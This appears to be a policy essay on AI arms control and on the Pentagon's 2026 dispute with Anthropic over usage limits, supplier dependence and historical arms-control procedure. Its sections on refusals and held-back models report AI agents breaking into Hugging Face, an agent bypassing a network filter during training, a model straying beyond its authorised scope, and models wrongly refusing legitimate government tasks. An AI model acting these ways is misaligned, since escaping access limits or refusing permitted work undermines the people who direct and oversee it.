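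But a matching fingerprint shows only that the program is the approved one. Someone still has to determine what that program does, and an army that updates its drones every week to cope with new jamming would need a new approval every week. A drone built to cheat might also report a false fingerprint. And a state could comply in peacetime while keeping the forbidden version on a disk.

Another method is for each side to check the other's conduct instead of its code. Each could keep sealed records of who approved every strike and open them only after an incident that killed the other side's people. This would reveal little in peacetime, but it would also prove nothing until the harm was done, and the rival would have to believe that nobody had altered the records.

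Training runs for leading models are easier to observe than the software on a drone. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare all training runs above a certain size and let the other country monitor them. The monitors might ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how busy they are. If the same chips also serve intelligence agencies and weapons programmes, the answers would show the other country how quickly its rival could mobilise computing power for a war and which buildings to attack first.

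Daley wants monitoring systems to report only whether a run complies and to let the inspected side check what information has left the building. He calls this "filterability" and admits nobody knows whether it would work against a hostile state.

Better technology may not help, because AI that is good at spotting a forbidden training run is also good at extracting secrets from harmless-looking data. The inspected side then shares less, the other side grows more suspicious, and its politicians demand more access. Daley's account of this cycle is plausible but untested, since no government has tried to monitor a rival's training runs by agreement.

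Even with perfect monitoring of this kind, a planner would learn little about the weapons he faces. A limit on large training runs would not restrict inexpensive drone guidance. It would restrict advanced models for planning and command, but less each year as developers learned to do more with the same chips. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, after three years a developer could train an equally capable model with an eighth of the computing power and stay below the threshold. Some models also improve when given more computing time to answer a question, which requires no new training run.

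### Which limits could hold

Lamberth and Scharre offer a good way to judge proposals like these. States have to want the limit, which depends on whether the weapon seems more horrible or destabilising than useful. The limit must also be clear, and states must be able to obey it and check that others do too. It should need the agreement of as few countries as possible.

The Shenzhen understanding has the advantage of involving only two countries, but it is unclear and cannot be verified. The narrow version may hold anyway, because arms control succeeds most often with weapons that nobody values highly, and few generals want software that can start a war without their involvement. A limit that did change military plans would be much harder to keep.

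AI also makes it harder to obey a limit reliably. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint soon collapsed. An autonomous drone that misidentified a target could likewise break an agreement without anyone deciding to.

The strongest opposition comes from Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They expect American courts and companies to enforce an agreement at home, while the Communist Party makes sure that Chinese companies ignore it. They also argue that China would gain if everyone slowed down, because it is behind in leading models and in the hardware to run them. They consider verification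 almost impossible because the same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack.

Those who expect China to cheat have some evidence on their side. Russia built missiles banned by a treaty while the treaty was in force, so a planner cannot safely rule out cheating. The evidence about China comes mainly from trade agreements, where a breach does not risk a war. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects Chinese statements in favour of international rules on AI, including Xi's call in 2026 for measures against loss of control. But a government that planned to cheat would make the same statements, so they prove little about China's intentions.

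The claim that a slowdown helps China is a persuasive objection to limits on training, but it hardly applies to an approval rule, which slows nobody's research and burdens whichever side has worse radio links or fewer operators. Dodge and Hochberg also go too far in saying that computing time and electricity cannot be inspected or capped. Data centres are large and draw a lot of power, which Daley thinks makes some monitoring possible. Their case is therefore much stronger against an uninspected cap on training than against a limit on use that would do little harm if China broke it.

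Other writers would accept less than a limit. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the September arrangements as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they restrain nobody and nobody can enforce or verify them. Such measures are voluntary steps that make rivals less secretive with each other and may prevent an accident from escalating. If a drone sank a coastguard boat by mistake, the drone's owner could use the channel to explain before the other side retaliated.

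It is uncertain whether anyone would believe the explanation, and the record so far is discouraging. The first US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, stalled. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends including technical experts in the delegations and limiting the talks to shared dangers such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems.

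Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that there are still few concrete scenarios of an AI error starting or worsening a war. Officials on both sides could begin by writing some, since they will need these scenarios anyway to decide which incidents to report.

Daley proposes a middle course between talks and limits, in which each side would warn the other of its large training runs but neither would cap them. This would make surprises less likely and require less trust than a cap. However, it appeals only to governments that expect any lead in AI to be temporary, because a country that hopes for a lasting advantage has no reason to announce that it is about to gain one. American leaders sound as if they want such an advantage. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and his administration has tightened restrictions on China's access to chips.

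A warning also has to arrive early enough to be useful. The imaginary port needed 22 months to get extra missiles, and a training run may last only a few months. Notice of a run would give the port time to revise its procedures and practise them, but not to buy much.

Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI researchers should help lead this work because diplomats lack the technical tools and definitions that an agreement would need. They accept that it may be too early for AI arms control and suggest starting with confidence-building measures. The test-ban talks partly support their argument. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that governments later used in the verification system for the 1996 treaty, but AI changes too quickly for that timetable. The earlier argument over three or seven inspections also shows that researchers can measure how much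 doubt remains, but governments have to decide whether to accept it.

### What a planner can assume

A planner should not rely on an unverified promise to reduce an enemy's attack unless the force could cope long enough to adjust if the promise proved false. Suppose a rival promises that a person will approve every drone strike, and analysts expect this to cut raids on the imaginary port from 100 drones to 60. The port cannot rely on that promise to save money by keeping fewer operators, because it would need 14 months to get them back if the rival sent 100 drones. It can rely on the promise if it keeps its full crew and only locks the automatic mode on its guns, because the captain in charge can unlock it in minutes.

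For the same reason, a force that trusts an unverified promise should prefer concessions it can reverse quickly. The rival will know this and may do the same, so neither side will feel much safer. A locked gun is still less likely to shoot down an airliner by mistake, so both sides would gain some protection from errors in their own software.

Given the Shenzhen understanding, an American planner can reasonably assume that Chinese leaders do not want software to start a war, though they probably did not want that before the meeting either. The planner should not assume that Chinese drones will wait for approval when they lose contact, or that Chinese officers in a hurry will call before they retaliate.

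He also has to consider how Beijing will see his own side's conduct. If American drones chose their own targets in a battle a general had ordered, Washington could say it had kept to the narrow version of the limit, while Beijing might believe it had broken the broad one. American commanders should record who approved each operation and what the approval covered, and decide in advance how much of that record they are willing to show.

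## When the AI developer sets the restriction

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the best-documented conflict over a developer restriction. In March 2026, after months of talks about two limits in Anthropic's usage policy, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove a model they had been using for classified work.

### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its counterintelligence agency cleared Anthropic for Top Secret projects after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 its AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

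Google, OpenAI and xAI signed similar contracts that month. All four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting", according to documents that The Intercept obtained by suing the government (Biddle, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026). But for a time, according to iTnews, Claude was the only general AI model available on the Pentagon's classified systems, so units that needed one for secret work had no substitute ready.

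Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and help with offensive cyber operations. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) lists weapons development as another permitted use. The policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both limits were only written rules, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

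In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, so the wording would have allowed them.

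Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each limit in his emails to Emil Michael. He said Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. A better model might remove the first objection but would strengthen the second, because it would make mass surveillance easier.

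### The break in February

In January US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Claude reportedly helped plan the raid, according to iTnews. An Anthropic executive then asked a military software supplier about Claude's use in an operation that media reports identified as the raid. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might object to a mission in progress. Judge Lin found no record of what the executive was worried about, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

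Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats are hard to reconcile because together they treat Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

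Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, before the deadline had passed, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that he had no legal authority to impose that ban.

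On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and on 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products. Between those dates, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." An official who really believed that Anthropic might sabotage a military operation would hardly have been so close to signing a contract with it.

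### Could Claude stop during an operation?

Michael feared that a model might stop working while troops were relying on it. At a technology conference days after the break, he said he had been alarmed by the terms of existing AI contracts, according to iTnews. He said the contracts contained dozens of restrictions and covered the commands responsible for air operations over Iran, China and South America. Some terms barred staff from planning an operation that might lead to explosions. If someone broke the terms, he said, the model could in theory "just stop in the middle of an operation". He did not name the company, and he may have been describing older terms than the ones Anthropic was still defending.

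Michael also told the California court that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. This is a poor arrangement for a commander, though Anthropic may have meant it as flexibility. The person who answers the phone may not have the clearance to hear the details, may need an hour to decide, or may say no.

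He also objected on democratic grounds to a company imposing policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed", since voters can remove a president who misuses AI but not Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates uncertainty for the armed forces whenever it reserves control over lawful uses of a model they depend on, which would make it a risk even if it never sabotaged anything.

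Anthropic's technical reply was that it cannot alter or shut down a copy of Claude on the Pentagon's systems, and that the copy does not change by itself. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before they install it. Claude Gov also keeps risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the software that records them cannot interrupt the model.

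The government offered no evidence against this. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he dropped the claim in a second statement and discussed only the risk from new versions. Judge Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

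That answers the fear of a remote switch, but a model can also refuse a task without the company doing anything, because it was trained to refuse some requests. If a model wrongly refused one request in 1,000 (an invented figure) and staff made 500 requests during an operation, the chance of at least one wrongful refusal would be about 39%, assuming the refusals are independent. To be 95% sure that the rate was no higher than one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 realistic requests in a row without a wrongful refusal. The Pentagon tests Claude with requests that imitate real work, but the number it uses is not public.

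The damage from a refusal depends on the job. An analyst who wants a summary can reword the request or read the report herself. If software is using Claude to act with nobody watching, one refusal might halt every later step. Neither Michael's public remarks nor the facts in Lin's order include a military operation that failed because Claude refused. The refusals Lin discusses happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them.

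### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C., because Hegseth had designated it under two laws. The law in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a sensitive system. In March Lin suspended the designation under that law, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 27 August she ruled that a company that openly insists on contract terms is not a saboteur, and that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it.

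Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped steps meant to prevent a hasty decision. The Pentagon's rules require a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. Hegseth was also supposed to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he did not do so in his letters. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, which everyone agreed it could do.

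The judges in Washington were more receptive to Hegseth's case from the start, and in April they refused to suspend the second designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military AI during a war. By then, according to Fox News, US forces had confirmed that they were using "advanced AI tools" against Iran and said that humans made the final decisions.

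At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions are fair, but they also apply to the models that would replace Claude.

On 25 September Katsas and Rao upheld the designation, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The case concerned a 2018 law covering the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the motive. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

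The majority took the danger to operations seriously. Katsas described the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). He noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). He also thought that balancing such risks was a job for the president and the defense secretary.

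But *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) points out that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after installation. The court's majority relied instead on the company's control over training and, in theory, over updates, and on the past refusals, although Anthropic had since resolved them.

The two courts therefore agree more about the technology than their rulings suggest, but they disagree directly about motive. Lin found that the government retaliated against Anthropic for its views, while Katsas and Rao found that the Pentagon acted over a contract term it considered essential.

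Published accounts give little of Henderson's reasoning. The Clearinghouse's summary says she argued that Anthropic did fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, but this must be a mistake, because that was the majority's position. She presumably argued that Anthropic did not fit the definition. Anthropic makes that case in its 13 October petition for a rehearing. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that, according to the petition, the majority turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that presumptively covers every government contractor.

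Anthropic has a point that the majority read "manipulate" too broadly. The majority took it to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to the petition as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on this reading the Pentagon could designate any of them. The definition would also cover a programmer who stops a ship's gun from firing at the ship's own mast. The law would then restrain the secretary very little, and suppliers would keep their contracts mainly by staying on good terms with him.

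A supplier in that position may hesitate to say that its model isn't ready for a task, which is a greater risk to an army than open disagreement. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology.

*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government asked the full appeals court on 18 November not to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) argues that a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018. Unless the court reverses this ruling too, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. Other federal agencies may still use Claude.

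### How the government replaced Claude

Some agencies began removing Claude before they knew who depended on it. On 2 March, days after Trump's order, the health department told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Claude and issued stop-work orders to Anthropic. The government's ban caused this pause and these stop-work orders, which are the clearest interruptions to national security work in Lin's account.

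Trade associations told Lin that the ban had also frozen contractors' partnerships and disrupted their work, and that some companies would have to redesign products to keep their Pentagon contracts. But one of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model to serve the Food and Drug Administration, so a substitute was available for at least some jobs.

The Pentagon allowed 180 days for the change, in effect admitting that it had no complete substitute for Claude in March. Anthropic's lawyers pointed out the contradiction in calling Claude a danger while requiring the company to supply it for up to six more months. The department didn't say which tasks needed the extra time, which would have been the most useful detail for estimating its dependence.

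The Pentagon's main response was to rely on other suppliers. OpenAI signed a new agreement with it within hours of the break with Anthropic. According to iTnews, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the department had accepted restrictions similar to Anthropic's. If so, the Pentagon had punished one company for limits it would accept from another. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI was a competitor that had just won the work.

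Drawing on documents obtained by The Intercept, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a contract amendment sought a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate paper shows that OpenAI and the government signed an amendment with the same number on 6 February, three weeks before the break with Anthropic.

OpenAI says the document is an early draft and that it rejected the phrase. A government lawyer told The Intercept that the document was the final contract, then withdrew the statement a few hours later, after the outlet contacted OpenAI. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers is marked as a draft. The final wording remains in dispute, but by OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon asked for such a model.

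A low refusal rate would address Michael's fear better than a change in contract terms, because it concerns what the model does during an operation. But it would also weaken any limits that OpenAI kept. If a model rarely refuses, a ban on autonomous weapons depends on the customer's honesty, as Anthropic's ban did. The word "minimal" alone also doesn't specify which refusals are mistakes. The Pentagon could reconcile a low refusal rate with OpenAI's limits by asking for few refusals on a list of agreed tasks and accepting refusals elsewhere.

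The limits that Google and xAI kept are harder to determine. Many of the released papers are heavily redacted, and in September The Intercept was still waiting for the papers on their use of classified networks. Hegseth told Anthropic that its competitors had never raised the same two concerns, but his claim is hard to reconcile with Altman's statement, so it is weak evidence about Google and xAI too.

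### Models that developers hold back

Developers also withhold or delay models when tests go badly. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

On 1 September OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber abilities. Axios reported, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), that only a small group of testers would get all of these abilities. Later that month an agent in a training run bypassed a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause further training of its most capable models, along with any "inference with tool-use", according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after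 agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

There is no public evidence so far that any of these decisions affected a military user. A pause in training does not affect models already in service, and the shelved release was a public one. The effect of the pause on inference is less clear, because inference means running a finished model. If that pause reached customers, it could have interrupted a service, but press reports described the pause as one in training. It is also unclear whether any of Astra's cyber testers are military.

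A right to all lawful uses would not have helped the Pentagon here, because a customer can't use a model that its developer has not released. A commander also shouldn't want a model that ignores its instructions. If a cyber unit used such a model against an enemy's radar network, the model might also attack a hospital's computers, even though the commander had placed them off limits.

In practice, a developer's restriction threatens plans that have set dates. Suppose a command plans to use a new model in an April exercise. It expects to receive the model in October and needs six months to test it and train staff. If the developer delays the release by four months, the command will not be ready until August. The planner should therefore keep the current version ready for April.

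### What a contract or a law can fix

A military force that depends on a private company's model can lose the use of it when the relationship with the supplier ends, the model refuses a task, or the next version is late. The main remedies protect against different losses.

| Remedy | The relationship ends | The model refuses a task | The next version is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | Helps if another model is already tested | Helps if another model accepts the task | Helps unless all are late |
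| Continuity period | Buys time | No help | No help |
| Frozen version | Helps if the force may keep it | No help | The force keeps an ageing model |
| Government-held model | Helps | Helps if staff can retrain it | Depends on the government's own engineers |
| Public law | No help alone | Settles who decides | No help |

Several suppliers are useful only if the force keeps a second model ready. Each model needs its own security tests, and staff have to learn how it goes wrong. Suppliers can also fail at the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in the summer of 2026, according to their own accounts. If Altman's description of OpenAI's limits is right, OpenAI could not have replaced Anthropic in the two uses that had caused the dispute.

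A continuity period is a fixed time after either side ends the contract during which the supplier promises to keep serving the force. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and a contract could turn such an offer into a duty. The period should last as long as the slowest important user needs to switch, which may be more than six months. But the clause would bind only the company. When the government ended the relationship in 2026, no promise from Anthropic could have protected a military unit from its own secretary's order to stop using Claude.

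Anthropic could not change the installed copies of Claude, so the Pentagon already had much of the benefit of a frozen version. Freezing a model stops the supplier from adding new limits without warning, but it also preserves the model's existing refusals and flaws. If an enemy finds wording that makes the model give bad advice, the force must either live with the weakness or accept an update. A good contract would let the force test the update alongside the old version and return to the old version if the new one refused more often.

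The government would be most independent if it held and ran its own model. It could train one, buy the right to modify a company's, or adapt an open model, which anyone can download. Its engineers could then remove the refusals that hindered legitimate work. They would also be responsible for testing the result, and the government would have to compete with private companies to hire them. If the government used an open model, an enemy could download the same one and look for ways to fool it.

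Compelling the developer would be a poor way to get such a model. If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act, he might have obtained Claude without the two limits, but not the willing help of the people who understand its failures. Amodei had told Michael that the limits came from knowledge of how these particular models behave, and removing them by order would not have made Claude better at distinguishing soldiers from civilians.

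A statute could replace company terms for uses that both sides think are too important to leave to a contract. Michael objected to rules that Congress had not passed, and Amodei has called for regulation of leading AI companies and thinks surveillance law is out of date. Both could accept a statute that set out when software may attack without a person's approval and how far the government may use AI to search Americans' data. The statute would apply to every supplier, so the Pentagon could not avoid a limit by changing companies, while any company that imposed a stricter limit would lose the work.

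A law takes longer to write than a usage policy, and models change in the meantime. Congress might also settle for a phrase as loose as "appropriate levels of human judgment", which would return the decision to the Pentagon. A law would be hard to enforce, too, because outsiders cannot see what happens on classified systems. Anthropic couldn't see it either, so a law would be little worse than a usage policy in this respect, but it would need inspectors cleared to read the records of what users asked the model to do.

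## Deciding inside government and revising the decision

A law or a contract can settle what a supplier may refuse to do, but government departments still have to agree on the limit and the plan. They often disagree, and several can stop a decision without formally opposing it.

### Who can block what

In the United States, the president decides whether to accept a limit, but the defense secretary controls the military plans and most of the funding requests. A secretary who dislikes a limit can undermine it without arguing with the president, either by leaving the substitute for the restricted capability out of the budget or by granting so many waivers that the limit has little effect.

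The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, only advise. But senators usually want their opinion before voting on a treaty, and the Chiefs used that influence to obtain their safeguards in 1963. Diplomats write and negotiate the text, so they may accept wording that the armed forces cannot plan around. Intelligence agencies estimate whether the country would notice a rival's cheating, and a pessimistic estimate gives a treaty's opponents their best argument. U.S. law also requires the Director of National Intelligence to report to Congress every June on whether other countries are keeping their arms control agreements.

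A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of the 100 can always defeat one. Either house of Congress can also refuse to pay for a substitute. An informal arrangement such as the Shenzhen understanding avoids the treaty vote, but the next president can easily drop it. In most parliamentary systems the government has a majority, so serious obstacles are more likely to come from inside the cabinet.

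Each of these groups should have to put its view in writing before the president commits the country. A sensible set of documents would be:

| Step | Document | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the aims | A page listing the dangers to reduce, in order | The president's national security staff |
| Trace dependence | The tasks affected, each with a grade, a date and the evidence | Military staff, with an outside check |
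| Draft the limit | The wording, and forecasts for no limit, a limit on one side and a limit on both | Diplomats and defence officials together |
| Assess the rival | How soon analysts would probably notice cheating | Intelligence agencies |
| Revise the plan | A new plan, with a schedule and a budget for substitutes | The defence department |
| Decide | A signed decision that records any objections | The president |
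| Review | A report on what has changed, by a fixed date | A named official |

The legislature votes on funding only about once a year, and the president may have to decide before it does. In that case, the president can make the limit take effect only when the funding is available. Some steps will also need repeating, since a change in the wording can change every grade in the second document.

### Reykjavik

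President Reagan took these steps in the wrong order when he met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Reykjavik in October 1986. *NSDD 250*, the directive Reagan signed after the summit, sets out the American offer. For five years, both sides would do only the research, development and testing that the 1972 treaty on missile defences permitted, and would halve their strategic nuclear arsenals. Over the next five years, they would eliminate all their remaining offensive ballistic missiles.

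Gorbachev wanted the United States to promise not to use its right to withdraw from the 1972 treaty, according to the State Department's official edition of *National Security Decision Directive 250*. He also wanted to confine tests of space weapons to laboratories. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

The government only then started to plan for a world without the missiles. Poindexter's *Guidance for Post-Reykjavik Follow-up Activities* records that Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked at a meeting on 27 October for guidance on how to study the question. Linhard's *NSDD on Post-Reykjavik Follow-up Activities* records that the staff took comments on the draft directive from Crowe, the defense secretary and the heads of the CIA and the arms control agency. The government should have consulted these officials about three weeks earlier.

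Reagan signed the directive on 3 November. By then critics were saying he had not properly consulted the Chiefs. In *JCS Response to NSDD–250*, Brooks and Linhard describe the Chiefs' task as planning "how (not whether)" to eliminate the missiles by 1996. Carlucci, in *Elimination of Ballistic Missiles*, adds that the plan could not increase the risk to the United States and had to fit within the Pentagon's existing budget limits.

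Those conditions may have been impossible to meet together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that giving up the missiles saved $20 billion a year and that the bombers, cruise missiles and troops needed to replace them cost $35 billion. The savings would cover only 57% of the replacement, so the Chiefs would have to accept more risk, spend more or take longer, all of which Reagan had ruled out.

The Chiefs gave Reagan their first assessment in December. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting*, they thought the change would require stronger conventional forces. General John Wickham of the Army said that the allies could afford to contribute but might not want to, and that the Soviet Union might strengthen its own conventional forces too. General P. X. Kelley of the Marine Corps pointed out that America's promise to protect its allies with nuclear weapons had "really depended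 on ballistic missiles". He doubted that the country could carry out the improvements his colleagues had described.

Crowe stressed the cost and the difficulty of verification. He also saw some benefit in Reykjavik, because it had brought the arms control process into sharper focus. According to Keel's *Initial JCS Report on Eliminating Ballistic Missiles*, Reagan approved the assumptions and methods of the Chiefs, who were to finish their report by 31 January 1987. The two governments never agreed to eliminate the missiles, so the plan was never tested.

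Reagan offered to give up ballistic missiles at Reykjavik without first asking the Chiefs, but this did less harm than might be expected. War on the Rocks notes that by December 1987 the two sides had negotiated the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and a basic formula for cuts in strategic weapons. If Reagan had asked the Chiefs first, they would probably have said no, and he might never have made an offer that changed the talks.

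That is a reasonable defence of bold proposals, but Reagan could have been just as bold if the Chiefs had spent a few weeks on a rough estimate beforehand. He could also have made the offer conditional on a military plan. If Gorbachev had said yes, the United States would have had ten years to replace weapons that its allies relied on, without knowing what to replace them with.

### Impact statements and compliance reviews

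Congress had already tried to make the government consider weapons and limits together. In November 1975 it required the executive branch to submit arms control impact statements with its funding requests, explaining how a proposed weapon might affect arms control policy and negotiations. Koplow's *Un-Repeal* points out that the model was the environmental impact statement.

GAO's *Statements that Analyze Effects of Proposed Programs on Arms Control Need Improvement* (1977), a report by Congress's auditors, gives the law's three purposes. The law was meant to make officials think systematically about the effects of new weapons, give Congress better information about them, and increase the influence of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a small agency that advised on arms control and took part in the negotiations. The auditors found that the statements had achieved none of this. They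 wrote of the first two sets that "Neither was satisfactory", but added that the administration was trying to improve later ones.

The statements' biggest weakness was probably that the administration wrote them about weapons it had already decided to buy. An official who concluded that a missile would damage the negotiations would have given Congress a reason to reject the president's budget. An early version of the bill would also have made the arms control agency's director a member of the National Security Council, according to a Defense Department letter in the Ford Library's *Arms Control and Disarmament* (1975). That might have mattered more than the statements, because the director could have objected before the administration decided to buy a weapon.

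The volume of work was another difficulty. GAO's *Improved Procedures Needed for Identifying Programs Requiring Arms Control Impact Statements* (1978) counted 300 budget items that met the law's criteria. If each item took one analyst two weeks (an invented figure), each annual budget would require about 12 years of work. In 1978 Congress let the government cover related programmes in a single statement, which saved time but made it easier to hide one awkward weapon among several harmless ones.

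Nobody could sue over a bad arms control statement, because the law barred courts from enforcing the requirement, as the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Arms control information* show. By contrast, environmental groups could sue over a poor environmental statement and delay the project, so agencies had to take those statements seriously. Congress dropped the requirement for arms control statements in 1994. The U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse* still imposes a duty to give the secretary of state full and timely information about certain programmes.

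Koplow wants to revive the statements, but the old criteria would suit AI badly. Apart from nuclear weapons, they mainly cover programmes that cost more than $50 million a year or $250 million in total. An army that bought 300,000 guidance modules a year at $100 each would spend only $30 million. The secretary of state or the department responsible can still include a cheaper programme if it may significantly affect arms control, but this depends on someone noticing the programme.

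The Pentagon's compliance reviews are narrower than impact statements, which could only inform Congress about a weapon, but stronger because they can stop a test or purchase. They date from the early 1970s, when the first big agreements with the Soviet Union took effect. An office planning a test or purchase that might raise a question under an arms control agreement has to clear it first with a group that includes lawyers, policy officials and military staff. If the group objects, the office has to redesign the test or give it up.

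The drawback is that the department judges its own compliance, mostly in secret, and the other side may disagree. Russia complained for years that American missile defence launchers in Romania could also fire cruise missiles banned by the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but the United States considered the launchers compliant. A review of an autonomous weapon could lead to a similar dispute after every software update.

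Neither procedure would have helped at Reykjavik. Impact statements were still required in 1986, but they had to cover only how weapons would affect arms control, not how an arms control proposal would affect military plans. Compliance reviews compare a programme with an agreement already in force, so they did not apply to an offer. They would also be of little help with the Shenzhen understanding, because it has no written text against which a lawyer could check a drone.

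### A plan that outgrew its limit

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty shows what can happen when military plans change but a limit on weapons does not. It originally let the United States and the Soviet Union each defend two places against long-range missiles, and from 1974 only one. It also banned them from developing, testing or deploying such defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers.

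In 1983 Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a missile defence that might use lasers and other weapons in space. The programme would eventually need tests that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty seemed to forbid.

In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed tests of new space-based missile defences after all. A statement attached to the treaty said that if defences "based on other physical principles" appeared in future, the two sides would discuss how to limit them. The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, argued that this left both countries free to develop and test new kinds of defence, such as lasers in space, as long as they didn't deploy them. Opponents, including some of the treaty's negotiators, replied that the ban on space-based defences covered every technology, and that the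 Senate had approved the treaty on that understanding.

Within days, after Congress and allies protested, the administration said it still thought the broad reading was correct but would keep its programme within the narrow one. Senator Sam Nunn studied the negotiating record and concluded that the broad reading was wrong, and Congress refused to fund tests that only the broad reading would allow. President Clinton's administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993.

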